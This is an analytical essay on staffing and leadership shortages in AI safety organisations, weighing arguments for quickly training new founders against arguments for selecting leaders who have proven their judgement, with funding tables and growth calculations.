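# Leadership shortages in AI safety and the case for training new leaders quickly

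## How AI safety organisations are staffed and funded

AI safety is the field of research, policy and supporting work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing severe harm. Some of this work happens in AI companies, universities and government institutes. Small non-profits funded by donations do much of the rest, and the people who run and fund them often say that money and junior researchers have become easier to find than people who can found, run or staff an organisation. Some of them want to train promising people as leaders in intensive programmes lasting a few weeks or months. Others would rather have future leaders prove themselves in the work first, or recruit people who have already run something elsewhere.

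### The work and the roles

Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, studies how to get useful work out of AI systems that might be acting against their users. Epoch AI publishes data on how fast AI is progressing. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) works on policy and trains newcomers to it. Other organisations do field-building, which means increasing the number, skill or coordination of people in the field. BlueDot Impact teaches courses, Kairos supports AI safety groups at universities, and 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, steers people towards jobs. Many of these organisations are tiny. Kairos had three employees until April 2026, according to Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026). That review draws on about three years of public posts on hiring, supplemented by five interviews with senior operations staff. Zurek had been in the field for four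 months and relied heavily on a few organisations that publish a lot, so the review is more reliable on what people in AI safety say about hiring than on how often it is true.

Researchers design experiments, write papers or analyse policy. Research managers supervise them and keep their projects moving. In Zurek's view, a good research manager need not be a great researcher, and good ones are particularly hard to find. Generalists manage projects, people or operations rather than specialising in research. An organisation can usually hire a generalist from any industry for finance or legal work, but running a fellowship or managing recruitment tends to require context, which is a working knowledge of the arguments about AI risk and of the field's organisations and people. Employers also look for mission alignment, meaning that a person shares the organisation's purpose closely enough to pursue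 it without supervision.

The field's leaders are founders, chief executives, executive directors and the heads of major functions such as operations, who are responsible for an organisation's direction and results. Founders create an organisation, which means finding colleagues, a plan and a first donor, while executives run one that already exists. In practice the roles overlap. Zurek believes that a significant share of AI safety non-profit leaders are or were researchers, but keeps no statistics on this and found no systematic data on leaders.

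Grantmakers work for donors. They assess proposals, renew support for existing organisations and sometimes look for someone to found a new organisation they think should exist. Zurek cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker, that 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide. Luke Muehlhauser, of the donor organisation Coefficient Giving, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that a new recruit would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. He was advertising the job, but the figure is plausible given the funders' budgets.

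### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest donor to AI safety organisations. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, puts its 2023 spending on AI safety at about $46 million. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and field-building, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026.

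The most recent comparison of donors is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), as it stood on 1 November. Manifund, an online grants platform, includes itself in the list.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M |
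| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Seven smaller funders together | about $32M | about $138M |

On these numbers, Coefficient supplied about 72 per cent of the listed giving in 2025 and is expected to supply about 54 per cent in 2026. Both percentages are rough because several entries are Manifund's best guesses and some money is counted twice, as Coefficient also gives to BlueDot, one of the smaller funders. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by 1 November; without its $250 million, Coefficient's expected share for 2026 rises to 62 per cent. In May 2026, Zurek estimated the share as "likely way over 50%". It therefore seems safe to say that Coefficient supplies more than half, though its share is probably falling as other donors arrive.

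The field depends on both Moskovitz's fortune and Coefficient, which are not quite the same thing. Moskovitz also put $29 million into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, alongside $34 million from Jaan Tallinn, the fund's original donor. Coefficient, meanwhile, increasingly distributes other donors' money, which came to over $200 million in 2025 across all its causes, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*. A well-known organisation can raise money from several funders at once. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the research non-profit's backers in 2025. But Coefficient declines whole categories of work because of constraints on its own public position, Zurek notes, and the people behind such projects may struggle to find money elsewhere.

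AI companies and governments pay for safety staff of their own, and none of that spending appears in the table.

### How many people, and how they get in

Nobody has a reliable count of how many people work in AI safety. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* gives a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. The later figure comes from a tally of about 1,100 full-time posts, roughly 600 technical and 500 non-technical. People make such tallies by listing the organisations known for AI safety and estimating the relevant staff at each. This method misses academics who do similar work under another name, and it can overcount at broad institutes where only a few people work on the subject. The count also depends heavily on the definition used. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 former BlueDot students hold full-time AI safety jobs, and if both figures used the same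 definition, almost everyone in the field would have taken a BlueDot course. Zurek looked for a dependable total for 2026 and found none. Given the number of people now in training, the true figure could easily be twice the 2025 tally.

Most newcomers enter AI safety through research. They take an introductory course or join a university group, then compete for a fellowship. Fellows do supervised work for a fixed term, usually a few months, while possible employers assess them, and they hope to move on to a junior research post. MATS, one of the best-known fellowships, accepted about 60 of 460 applicants (13 per cent) in the summer of 2023, according to McAleese. Many fellowships now accept fewer than 3 per cent, according to research that Zurek had not yet published.

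About 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, across about 20 programmes. About seven programmes train people for non-research work, with some 300 fellows in total. 80,000 Hours compares 2,000 research fellows with 300 non-research fellows, using figures from Kairos and Constellation. These two field-building organisations train people for non-research work, so they have an interest in showing that too few others do. The line between the two categories is also unclear. Zurek counts 15 to 20 fellowships for governance and policy alone, some of which train people for research and some for government. But the gap is roughly seven to one, so even fairly large counting errors would not close it.

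An aspiring generalist has no comparable sequence of steps. The large fellowships select for research skill, and employers treat a fellowship as proof that a candidate knows the field and is committed to it. In Zurek's judgement, generalists are left mostly with personal connections.

### What it means to be short of people

An organisation or field is talent-constrained when it would gain more from another suitable person than from the money that person costs. This test comes from 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), which applied it to whole causes and to one type of skill at a time. McAleese adds a price, asking whether the field would be better off with one more talented person or with that person's salary of, say, $100,000. A funding-constrained field would gain more from the money, because suitable people are waiting and nobody can pay them.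 An organisation can have both constraints or neither, as 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* (2018) pointed out; its real difficulty may be a lack of managers. A lack of managers limits absorptive capacity, the number of new people a field can supervise and employ well at a given time.

A hypothetical institute has funding, six junior researchers and one manager, who can supervise at most six people. It advertises for a head of operations at $150,000, and 400 people apply. One applicant in ten knows the field well, and one in ten has run an organisation's operations before. If the two traits are unrelated, one applicant in a hundred, or four people, will have both. Three of them accept jobs elsewhere and the fourth does badly in the trial task. The institute has rejected hundreds of applicants, many of them able, and still has no head of operations.

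The institute is talent-constrained in its search for a head of operations. It already has $150,000 for the salary but cannot fill the post, so another $150,000 would not help. The right person would help a great deal, perhaps by taking enough administration off the manager to make room for three more researchers. If the three candidates who went elsewhere would have accepted $200,000, and the institute could not raise the difference, then the constraint would be funding. If the institute instead wanted to train ten of the brightest rejected applicants, it could not, because its only manager already has a full team.

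Real employers describe much the same thing. 80,000 Hours reports that one round of the IAPS policy fellowship drew thousands of applications, while a vacancy for someone to help run the fellowship drew only a few qualified ones. The article reporting this urges readers to take up this sort of work. A reader asked Muehlhauser why Coefficient did not hire some of the many bright young people who want such jobs. He said that it does hire recent graduates as grantmakers and that they have done well, but that it can take on only so many before it needs more experienced managers.

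### Where the talent-gap claim came from

The vocabulary used to discuss staffing and funding in AI safety is older than most of the field's organisations. It comes from effective altruism, a movement that studies how people can do the most good with their money and careers, and whose donors paid for much of the early work on AI safety. In its first years the movement was known for advising people to earn high salaries and give much of the money away. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours argued in 2015 that this advice had gone too far, because several of the movement's favoured causes, including AI safety, needed skilled people more than donations. Elon Musk had recently given $10 million for AI safety research, Open Philanthropy had added the $1 million it thought necessary to cover the remaining good proposals, and other wealthy donors were holding back because there were too few researchers.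 Todd thought higher pay would not help much, since the skills took years to acquire. Surveys of the movement's leaders in 2017 and 2018 were consistent with his view. *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (80,000 Hours, 2018) reports that the median respondent would have given up several hundred thousand dollars in donations to keep a recent junior hire, and millions to keep a senior one. The article also addresses the awkward fact, noticed by readers, that these organisations had hired only 30 to 50 people in the past year.

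*EA doesn't have a talent gap* (2018) argued that shortages differ so much from cause to cause that no general gap exists. In November 2018 80,000 Hours conceded much of this. It wrote that fields run short of specific skills, often because the requirements are so narrow, and that a shortage is then evidence that most people cannot fill the post. A typical hiring round takes 1 to 10 per cent of applicants, so an employer three times as keen to hire as average would still reject most of them. Three months later, in *After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019), a pseudonymous applicant who had ranked 16th among some 6,000 German medical students described making 20 applications, which took seven to eight weeks of full-time work and produced no offer. The jobs were in long-term research, grantmaking and movement-building, and few concerned AI directly. Richard Ngo observed in *The career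 and the community* (2019) that careful wording could not undo the social signal sent when the people giving career advice worked at the movement's organisations, where the prestige and connections were. In April 2019 80,000 Hours added a warning to the 2015 essay that it might mislead anyone who read it without the later corrections, and in May, in *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019), it allowed that the leaders' valuations might be wrong. This left a narrower claim about shortages of particular skills. For AI, the 80,000 Hours list of 2018 named machine-learning researchers, strategy researchers, policy experts, and people who understood the long-term issues and could run a non-profit with fewer than 50 staff.

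## The case for training leaders now

Some people in AI safety now think that the shortage of people able to run organisations will not cure itself, and that the field should set about producing leaders much as it already produces researchers. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Someone who founds or runs an organisation makes many other people's work possible, and so adds more than one further researcher would.
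2. Status, pay and the existing entry programmes steer able people into research and away from leading.
3. Money for AI safety, and the amount of work worth paying for, are growing faster than leaders appear.
4. The field should therefore produce leaders on purpose, and start now.

Ryan Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*, touches on every step of the argument. Kidd, who is co-executive director of the MATS fellowship, warns that he has a conflict of interest and that the essay, which he wrote with ChatGPT, has less evidence than he would like. Kairos and Constellation defend the claims about incentives and money in an April 2026 post that also announced their own training programme, the Generator Residency. Asya Bergal, a field-building grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, makes the multiplier argument most carefully. Her team funds MATS, BlueDot and Constellation.

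Nearly everyone who argues for training leaders now runs or funds the kind of programme that would expand as a result. They may still be right, since they see more applicants and vacancies than anyone else, and some presumably built their programmes because they already believed there was a shortage. But several share a funder, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

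The conclusion also depends on people being able to learn to lead quickly, which the three premises do not establish. Without that assumption, a reader could accept all three premises and decide instead to pay leaders more or hire them from other fields. Crash training here means deliberate preparation for leadership in days, weeks or months instead of years, though the advocates do not use the term. Kairos and Constellation come closest to defending its speed, saying that in their experience motivated junior people pick up the skills fairly quickly.

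### Earlier versions of the argument

The pseudonymous Effective Altruism Forum user casebash (2019) asked which unfilled role most limited the movement. One reader answered that it needed more formidable people. Another suggested leadership, saying that the movement had leaders but hardly any whom people would follow into battle.

A year later, three people tried to produce founders deliberately. *What we learned from a year incubating longtermist entrepreneurship* (Kagan, Leung and Clifford, 2021) describes their project, which ran from April 2020 to May 2021 with money from Open Philanthropy. The project tested ways of helping people start organisations aimed at improving the long-term future, using interviews, market research and three pilot programmes, including a fellowship. It closed because of staffing problems and the organisers' doubts about its direction and value.

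Marius Hobbhahn made an early call for more AI safety founders in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), when he had just started Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. He reported that Apollo's hiring round had attracted far more good candidates than it could employ, probably enough to start a handful of new organisations. MATS and similar programmes were also turning strong people away. He acknowledged that, as a founder, he might be biased. After training more than 5,000 people, BlueDot came to much the same view, writing in *Announcing Incubator Week v2* that the field needed new organisations as well as more people for the existing ones. BlueDot was advertising an incubator, a programme that helps people find co-founders, advice and first funding.

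Hobbhahn wanted more organisations because good researchers had nowhere to go. He did not argue that the field must act before leaders emerge on their own, and later advocates do not quite argue this either. Kidd comes closest, since he thinks that public interest and investment are moving towards AI safety and that the field can steer them only if it recruits and deploys founders fast enough. He adds that training programmes and incubators arrived late.

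### How a leader multiplies other people's work

Bergal starts by comparing two ways someone could spend a few weeks or months. They could either do direct work, meaning research or policy, or persuade an equally talented friend to make a career of it. If the friend agrees, the field gains a whole career, and the persuader's lifetime contribution almost doubles.

Bergal says that this depends on how good the persuader's own work would have been and how easy it is to persuade people of similar ability. Most of her evidence concerns the second point. In 2020 and 2023 her team surveyed people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on catastrophic risks, and asked them to name the four greatest influences on their careers, without suggesting answers. Of the 329 who answered in 2023, 60 per cent named a programme or organisation that her team funded. A quarter named a university group and a fifth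 named 80,000 Hours. Bergal acknowledges that the team found some respondents through the organisations it was assessing, that people knew a funder was asking, and that the answers mostly describe events of 2020 to 2022.

The survey gives decent evidence that programmes change what people work on. Leadership is a different matter, because a founder does not usually create the people who join the new organisation. They would have done something else. Suppose a researcher is thinking of founding an organisation with *n* staff. Each would do work worth *v* there and *u* elsewhere, and the founder's own research would have been worth *r*. Founding the organisation then adds

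*n*(*v* − *u*) − *r*.

If eight staff would otherwise have done work worth half as much, and *v* and *r* both equal 1, the gain is 8 × 0.5 − 1 = 3, which is a good use of one researcher's time. If they would have found nearly equivalent jobs, worth 0.9, the result is 8 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.2, and the founder should have stayed in research. Hobbhahn's rejected candidates matter because people whom no organisation has room for have poor alternatives in the field, so a new employer adds a lot.

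BlueDot goes much further, telling prospective founders in *Incubator Week* that an organisation can have orders of magnitude more impact than one person doing direct work. Some organisations surely do, but a programme deciding how many to start needs to consider the average impact of new ones. A reader of Kidd's essay also objected that multipliers are easy to overestimate because recruits drift from the important problem to an easier one that does not matter, and accused MATS of letting this happen. If that is right, *v* may be close to zero, and a larger staff will not help.

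Bergal concludes that many recent hires at larger organisations such as Apollo, Redwood and Anthropic's safety teams could found a field-building organisation, or join one early enough to shape its strategy, and would achieve more by doing so. When she put this to Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, he thought that anyone with the ability should strongly consider it, but he did not know how many of them had it. Her argument depends on how many do, which nobody has measured.

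### Status, pay and temperament

Kidd argues that few people try to lead because talented newcomers do best as researchers, who have higher status, often better pay, and easier access to offices and advisers. He thinks some would-be founders leave AI safety altogether. He traces the pattern to the academics and technical workers who started the movements that the field grew out of. He also blames 80,000 Hours for giving most of its publicity to researchers, and grantmakers for holding back young organisations, sometimes deliberately, because they thought rapid growth was risky.

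Chris Clay had made a similar complaint on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2025. As Longterm Wiki summarises it, leaders of AI safety organisations broadly agree that research is not the most neglected career, yet nearly all entry programmes train researchers. Their graduates then have an advantage in hiring, even for jobs outside research.

The sevenfold gap between research fellows and other fellows is good evidence that the entry programmes lean towards research. Kidd's evidence that the field rewards technical prestige is weaker. He names eight successful founders in research-heavy roles, including Hobbhahn and Shlegeris, but most of them lead research organisations and would need to understand research whatever its prestige.

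Kidd also believes that concern about AI and a founder's temperament rarely go together. He thinks the people most alert to catastrophe tend to be sceptical, cautious and drawn to theory, whereas founders win over investors and release unfinished products. He gives no data for this. One reader asked whether the obvious examples of AI safety founders are the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind, all of them large AI companies. Kidd replied that he was thinking of organisations such as Redwood, Apollo, BlueDot and MATS.

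If Kidd is right about temperament, a short course can only help so much. A few weeks of teaching can explain how to write a budget or run a hiring round, but will probably not make a cautious person bold. Kidd proposes attracting more people who already have the temperament. Most of his other proposals concern rewards and access: more podcast interviews with founders, a proper place for founding in career guides, grant programmes specifically for new organisations, and introductions to advisers and donors. Incubators are only one of his many proposals. His essay therefore makes a better case for rewarding leaders than for teaching them.

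### Generalists and the missing career ladder

Kairos and Constellation address training more directly. They describe a lack of generalists as the field's binding constraint, the shortage that currently most limits what it can achieve with its money and ideas. The generalists they have in mind include programme managers, grantmakers, chiefs of staff, founders and heads of organisations. They draw on two years of running programmes, their own hiring, and conversations with about 30 senior leaders over six months.

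By their account, an advertisement for a research post attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while one for a non-research post often attracts hundreds of applicants, of whom only zero to five are qualified. They claim that good generalists are harder to find than good researchers, not that generalists are worth more.

Kairos and Constellation blame the shortage of field-building generalists on the lack of a career ladder like the one for researchers. An aspiring generalist typically runs a university group and hopes that a field-building organisation notices. Kairos and Constellation estimate that organisations hire only five to ten of these generalists a year from the existing programmes. Employers will not give important operational jobs to untested juniors, who have nowhere else to prove themselves. The two organisations think the supply has shrunk because research programmes have expanded,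 some older routes have closed, and people who expect advanced AI soon have become anxious about spending time on anything else.

This is a plausible account of why so few generalists get through, and it fits the fellowship numbers. The figure of none to five is harder to interpret because it comes from experience and anecdote, and counts only applicants with strong mission alignment, a good deal of context and general competence. An employer that asked for less context would find more candidates. It also matters which qualities are missing, because a three-month programme can supply context, references and one finished project, but can do less about experience. A reader of *AI safety is maturing*, a forum post about how generalists enter the field, suggested that motivated juniors may be plentiful and that experience, which takes years to gain, is scarce.

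### Eight years of growth

Kidd quantifies the claim that leaders appear too slowly. He writes that applications to mentor at MATS are growing by a factor of 1.5 a year, and applications from would-be fellows are growing even faster. "Deployed research talent", by which he seems to mean researchers working in AI safety, is growing by a factor of only 1.25 a year. He wants the field to be 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, and names training programmes and founders as the main constraints.

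Growth of 1.25 times a year for eight years gives 1.25⁸, or about 6. The field would miss even the bottom of his range.

| Growth per year | Size after eight years | Years to grow tenfold | Years to grow a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 6 times | 10.3 | 20.6 |
| 1.33 times | 10 times | 8 | 16 |
| 1.5 times | 26 times | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| 1.78 times | 100 times | 4 | 8 |

At the current growth rate, the roughly 600 technical posts in the 2025 tally would become about 3,600. Kidd's range of tenfold to hundredfold growth would mean 6,000 to 60,000 posts. The field would need to grow slightly faster than it does now to reach the lower end, and faster than even the queue of mentors at MATS to reach the upper end.

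If the counts are roughly right, AI safety grew 20- to 30-fold in eight years, from a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 to about 1,100 in 2025. That is about 50% a year, and it happened with very few programmes for founders. A tiny field can multiply more easily than a larger one, so the old rate may no longer be possible, but this history weakens the idea that tenfold growth in eight years requires a new supply of trained leaders.

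Kidd's figures also do not show what is holding researchers back. A lack of founders would explain why more people want to work in AI safety than find a place, but so would a lack of money, higher hiring standards, or the growing fame of MATS. His argument does have some support from MATS's mentor applications, since the programme took every mentor who applied in the summer of 2022 and only 27 per cent for the winter of 2026. Unless most of the new applicants were unsuitable, some experienced people were willing to supervise but had no programme to do it in. However, MATS has an interest in that conclusion. *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, a BlueDot podcast episode with Kidd, says that MATS has grown from 15 participants to 175 and plans to grow tenfold again.

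Funding is a better comparison. Coefficient's commitments to technical safety, security and field-building doubled between 2024 and 2025, and it expects them to almost triple in 2026. If Kidd's rate is even roughly right, funding is now growing much faster than the number of researchers. 80,000 Hours also observes that the AI industry is expanding faster than AI safety in both money and staff, so demand may be growing too.

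Kairos and Constellation expect funding to grow considerably over the next two or three years, and they argue that the new money will go unused without people to spend it well. If skills are as slow to acquire as 80,000 Hours thought in 2015, this is also a reason to start training leaders before the money arrives.

### The Anthropic pledges

Much of that expectation concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Several of its seven founders have ties to effective altruism, and all seven have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. In March 2026 Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the pledges at $37.8 billion, based on a valuation of $380 billion. (Transformer covers AI, and its main funder is Coefficient Giving.) By October they were worth nearly $80 billion at the latest private share price (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s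 founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. At the offer price of $83, the founders' pledges to donate came to $112 billion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), which takes its title from Anthropic's description of the pledges in its filing for the share sale. The pledges are not legally binding, and the founders have not decided how much they will give, when, or to whom. They also cannot sell their shares yet, because restrictions last for up to a year, although some shares may become available after about six months.

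Other Anthropic money could arrive sooner. About half of the company's staff pledge shares to charity through a scheme in which Anthropic adds one or three shares for each one pledged. Canelakes cites an estimate of $23 billion in staff pledges and $53 billion in matching shares, at $95 a share. According to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026), staff could sell a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading, but many must wait until spring 2027 to sell or give away most of the rest. Anthropic has also put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $74 billion in late November, into a Public Benefit Fund, but has announced no timetable for spending the money.

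Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that charities working on global health and animal welfare hope for a share. Some AI safety organisations could not take the money. METR, which tests the capabilities of AI models, told Transformer that it does not accept donations from AI companies or their executives.

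Even a tenth of the founders' $112 billion, spread over ten years, would add about $1.1 billion a year to the field's funding. Manifund expects roughly $1.85 billion from all the funders on its list in 2026, and the field has only a few dozen grantmakers to handle that existing sum. To recruit founders for a 12-week programme in Berkeley, Manifund told applicants that "vast torrents" of philanthropic money would come from Anthropic's employees and the OpenAI Foundation, and that this was an excellent time to start a company.

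### What happened with FTX

People in effective altruism have prepared for a large increase in funding before, but one of the movement's largest fortunes disappeared in 2022. Benjamin Todd (2021), in *Is effective altruism growing?*, had estimated that the funds committed to the movement had grown by about 37 per cent a year since 2015, to around $46 billion, while its membership had recently grown by 10 to 20 per cent a year.

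That fortune belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its charitable arm launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 and gave money quickly. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's staff had already resigned over possible "deception or dishonesty", as Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*. Some researchers never received the grants they had been promised, while others tried to repay theirs before a court could order them to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report.

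The FTX sums were smaller than people tend to remember. *How FTX's collapse impacts AI* repeats a *New York Times* figure of more than $530 million given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations. But $500 million of that went to Anthropic, and the Future Fund had earmarked only $30 million for AI safety. A reader of the essay *The funding conversation we left unfinished* put the fund's total awards for all causes at $150 million to $200 million.

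Even so, the collapse disrupted careers. Open Philanthropy paid $753,162 to help individual grantees move on to something else. That figure excludes its support for organisations and any losses that people bore themselves. One forum commenter recalled people leaving well-paid jobs to start AI safety organisations, then competing with many more rivals for the same amount of money as before. The commenter guessed that hundreds had made costly career decisions they would regret without FTX's money, though nobody seems to have counted them.

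Unlike FTX, Anthropic has a real product and real revenue. According to Transformer, Jeff Kaufman of the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio thinks courts would not claw back donations of honestly earned shares even if the whole industry crashed. The donations could still shrink or never arrive. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $87.64 on their third day of trading, a fall of 21 per cent, and the founders may change their minds.

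The precedent is a stronger argument against founding organisations than against training founders. Someone who takes a three-week course and keeps their job loses little if the donors never come, but someone who resigns, hires six people and signs a lease because they expect the money could lose a great deal, as could the people they hired. The case for training would be safer resting on the money that Coefficient and others are already committing, which has grown quickly enough to support it without Anthropic money.

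Plentiful funding also changed who applied. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* describes complaints from spring 2022 that people were feigning interest in effective altruism to get grants. Kidd thinks strict selection can protect quality as the field grows, but a programme that offers money to new founders during a funding boom will have to examine their motives carefully.

### Whether good founders need the help

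One objection is that great founders will succeed without a programme, so programmes mostly help people who are not great founders. Kidd agrees that many founders succeed alone, but notes that Y Combinator, the best-known programme for technology start-ups, has produced some great companies. He says more resources are unlikely to do harm and would help people who lack access to the shared offices where grantmakers and other influential people in AI safety spend their time. Without Icecone, a workshop on AI risk held in the winter of 2021–22, he says he would probably have struggled to make the connections and good impressions that helped MATS grow.

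The Y Combinator example is weak evidence. The programme chooses from a very large pool of ambitious people, and many of those it picks might have done well anyway. Measuring its effect would require comparing them with similar founders it turned away. Extra resources can also do harm if they take up the time of the few experienced people who could be running something, or lead a good researcher to become a poor executive.

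Kidd's own story is more persuasive, and Hobbhahn's is similar. He told Bergal that Apollo would definitely not exist without MATS, which gave him time to develop a research agenda and a place to find his first colleagues. He also credited people who encouraged him to try and personal grants, which removed his worries about leaving a secure path. Bergal picked her examples to show field-building at its best, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens. But they suggest that capable founders can need help, and that a fairly short programme can sometimes give it.

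Kidd and Hobbhahn, however, mostly describe gaining time, money, colleagues and introductions. Icecone was about AI risk and MATS trains researchers, and neither man says he learned to manage staff or run an organisation there. Their accounts support introducing promising founders to donors and possible colleagues, but they are much weaker evidence that a short course can make someone a competent executive. *The management capacity gap in animal advocacy* describes a similar situation, with rapid growth, too few managers and large new donations expected within 12 to 18 months. It recommends preparing leaders earlier, but with continuing support, because one-off training will not close the gap.

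## The case for letting leaders prove themselves first

Other people in AI safety want the field to choose leaders who have already shown good judgement about AI risk. Oliver Habryka made the most detailed case for this in November 2025, in a long exchange with Kidd under *AI safety undervalues founders*. He agrees with Kidd that many more people should found organisations, but disagrees about who should. He thinks the best organisations had founders who wrote a lot and developed their own understanding of the problem while running the organisation. He wants new founders to publish their thinking, or at least to spend a substantial period with a mentor who does.

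Habryka admits that even a record of writing does not predict success very well, and that he does not know what would. Like Kidd, he also has interests at stake. He runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, the forum where the exchange took place and where many people would do the writing he recommends. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a conversation between Austin Chen and Habryka, Chen says that Habryka also has plans for a better system for distributing AI safety grants.

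### Charities have no customers to correct them

Imagine two people who each start an organisation with a poor idea. One sells accounting software that does not work well. Her customers stop paying within a year, and she has to fix the software or close. The other uses a donor's money to run free workshops for young researchers. The participants enjoy the workshops, and the donor hears about this and renews the grant. If the workshops steer people towards research that will not help, the mistake may go unnoticed for years unless the founder understands the research well enough to see that it is going wrong.

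This is Habryka's main reason for wanting leaders with their own view of AI risk. He thinks such a view matters much more in AI safety than at Y Combinator start-ups, where the market eventually punishes mistakes. Another reader of Kidd's essay thought AI safety charities do get feedback, but from the wrong people: funders, AI companies, and whoever has prestige in the San Francisco Bay Area. This reader distrusted people who set out to build an army of researchers, and preferred "reluctant founders", who see work that needs doing and start a team because they cannot do it all themselves.

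Kidd (2023) had already accepted much of the premise. In *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, he wrote that research on making AI systems do what people intend has little "ground truth" compared with most of science, so its leaders need their own account of how AI could cause a disaster and how their work would help prevent it. He thought it fairly easy to train or hire research contributors and much harder to find research leaders. His answer was good mentors and a group of peers. The two men therefore have similar views on research organisations.

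Habryka and Kidd disagree more about everyone else. Habryka complained that the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's groups and conferences, had gone many years without a leader with research experience. He thought Open Philanthropy's community-building had suffered from a poor understanding of AI, and that MATS's biggest problem was that almost nobody on its staff was a great researcher. Kidd replied that Open Philanthropy had employed several excellent researchers, and that he would not have diagnosed the Centre's problems that way. To make up for what its staff do not know, MATS uses a "chain of trust", described in *MATS mentor selection*, in which advisers choose mentors and mentors choose participants.

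One critic accused MATS of dropping mentors who worked on the real problems. Kidd explained that the case concerned two people and that a committee with experts in their field had informed the decision. The critic answered that deferring to committees is an easy way to avoid responsibility, but he also called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation he had come across. If he is right on both counts, MATS is an example of what Habryka fears, a capable organisation whose leaders cannot tell whether it is heading in the right direction.

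But if results seldom show whether a leader's judgement was good, they seldom show whether a candidate's is either. A reader asked Habryka how anyone identifies good strategic thinking, since the criteria seemed fuzzy. Published essays help because other people can examine the reasoning, but those readers may share the writer's mistakes, and a good reputation on LessWrong is partly another form of prestige.

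### Drifting towards what AI companies will buy

A founder without a firm view of the problem may end up serving whoever pays. Habryka expects that young people encouraged to start something in "AI safety" will, by default, make reinforcement-learning environments and sell them to the large AI companies. The companies train their models on these practice tasks, which can make the models more capable as well as better behaved. He guesses, without confidence, that such businesses mostly make things worse, but he is fairly sure they do not make things much better.

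Kidd knew of only two such companies that had come out of AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organisations that he thought promoted safety. Habryka replied that the business had only recently become very profitable, so nobody should expect many examples yet, and he offered to bet that many more would appear within one or two years. Another commenter defended the work, arguing that training models to lie less and take fewer reckless initiatives reduces the danger, but thought that people who understand AI safety deeply could usually do something more useful.

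Kidd's count is stronger evidence against the narrow prediction than against the general one. A founder can drift without selling anything to an AI company, for example by choosing a project because funders already recognise it. One reader feared that Kidd's advice to circulate pitches and apply to incubators would produce a fifth organisation testing AI models and a fourth studying their internal workings. The reader thought the best reason to found something is that everyone else is neglecting a problem. Habryka also offered Kidd a five-year bet on how several recent organisations would turn out, to be judged by a panel of trusted outsiders. Such a panel's judgement would be a better test than a count of start-ups.

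### Attracting the wrong people

Kidd proposes recruiting widely and keeping standards high at the later stages, when people apply for grants or for programmes like MATS. Habryka doubts that standards would stay high, because of adverse selection, in which buyers cannot judge quality and the people with the worst goods are the most eager to sell.

Habryka explained the idea in *Paranoia*, an essay he published the same week, using the standard example of used cars, where a "lemon" is a car with hidden defects. Suppose, using invented prices, that a sound car is worth $10,000 to a buyer, its owner will not sell for less than $8,000, and a lemon is worth $2,000. If nine cars in ten are sound, a buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay up to $9,200, and the sound cars sell. If half are lemons, the buyer will pay only up to $6,000, so owners of sound cars keep them and only lemons remain on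 sale. Buyers can normally protect themselves by having a mechanic inspect the car, but in his version the dishonest dealer also owns the inspection business.

Grantmakers similarly struggle to distinguish applicants who understand AI risk and want to reduce it from those who have learned which phrases, fellowships and referees will impress a funder. As the money and prestige increase, people have more reason to learn these signals. Grantmakers may respond with smaller grants, more conditions and longer checks, until capable founders with other options give up. Habryka adds that rejected applicants often believe the field owes them something. At worst, he thinks, they organise and try to weaken the field's judgement so that they can get in. He compares this with the pressure on elite universities to lower admission standards and inflate grades.

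Kidd said he had felt little pressure of this kind when selecting people for MATS, Manifund and the London office LISA, though he acknowledged it might come later. He also thought universities had survived similar pressure.

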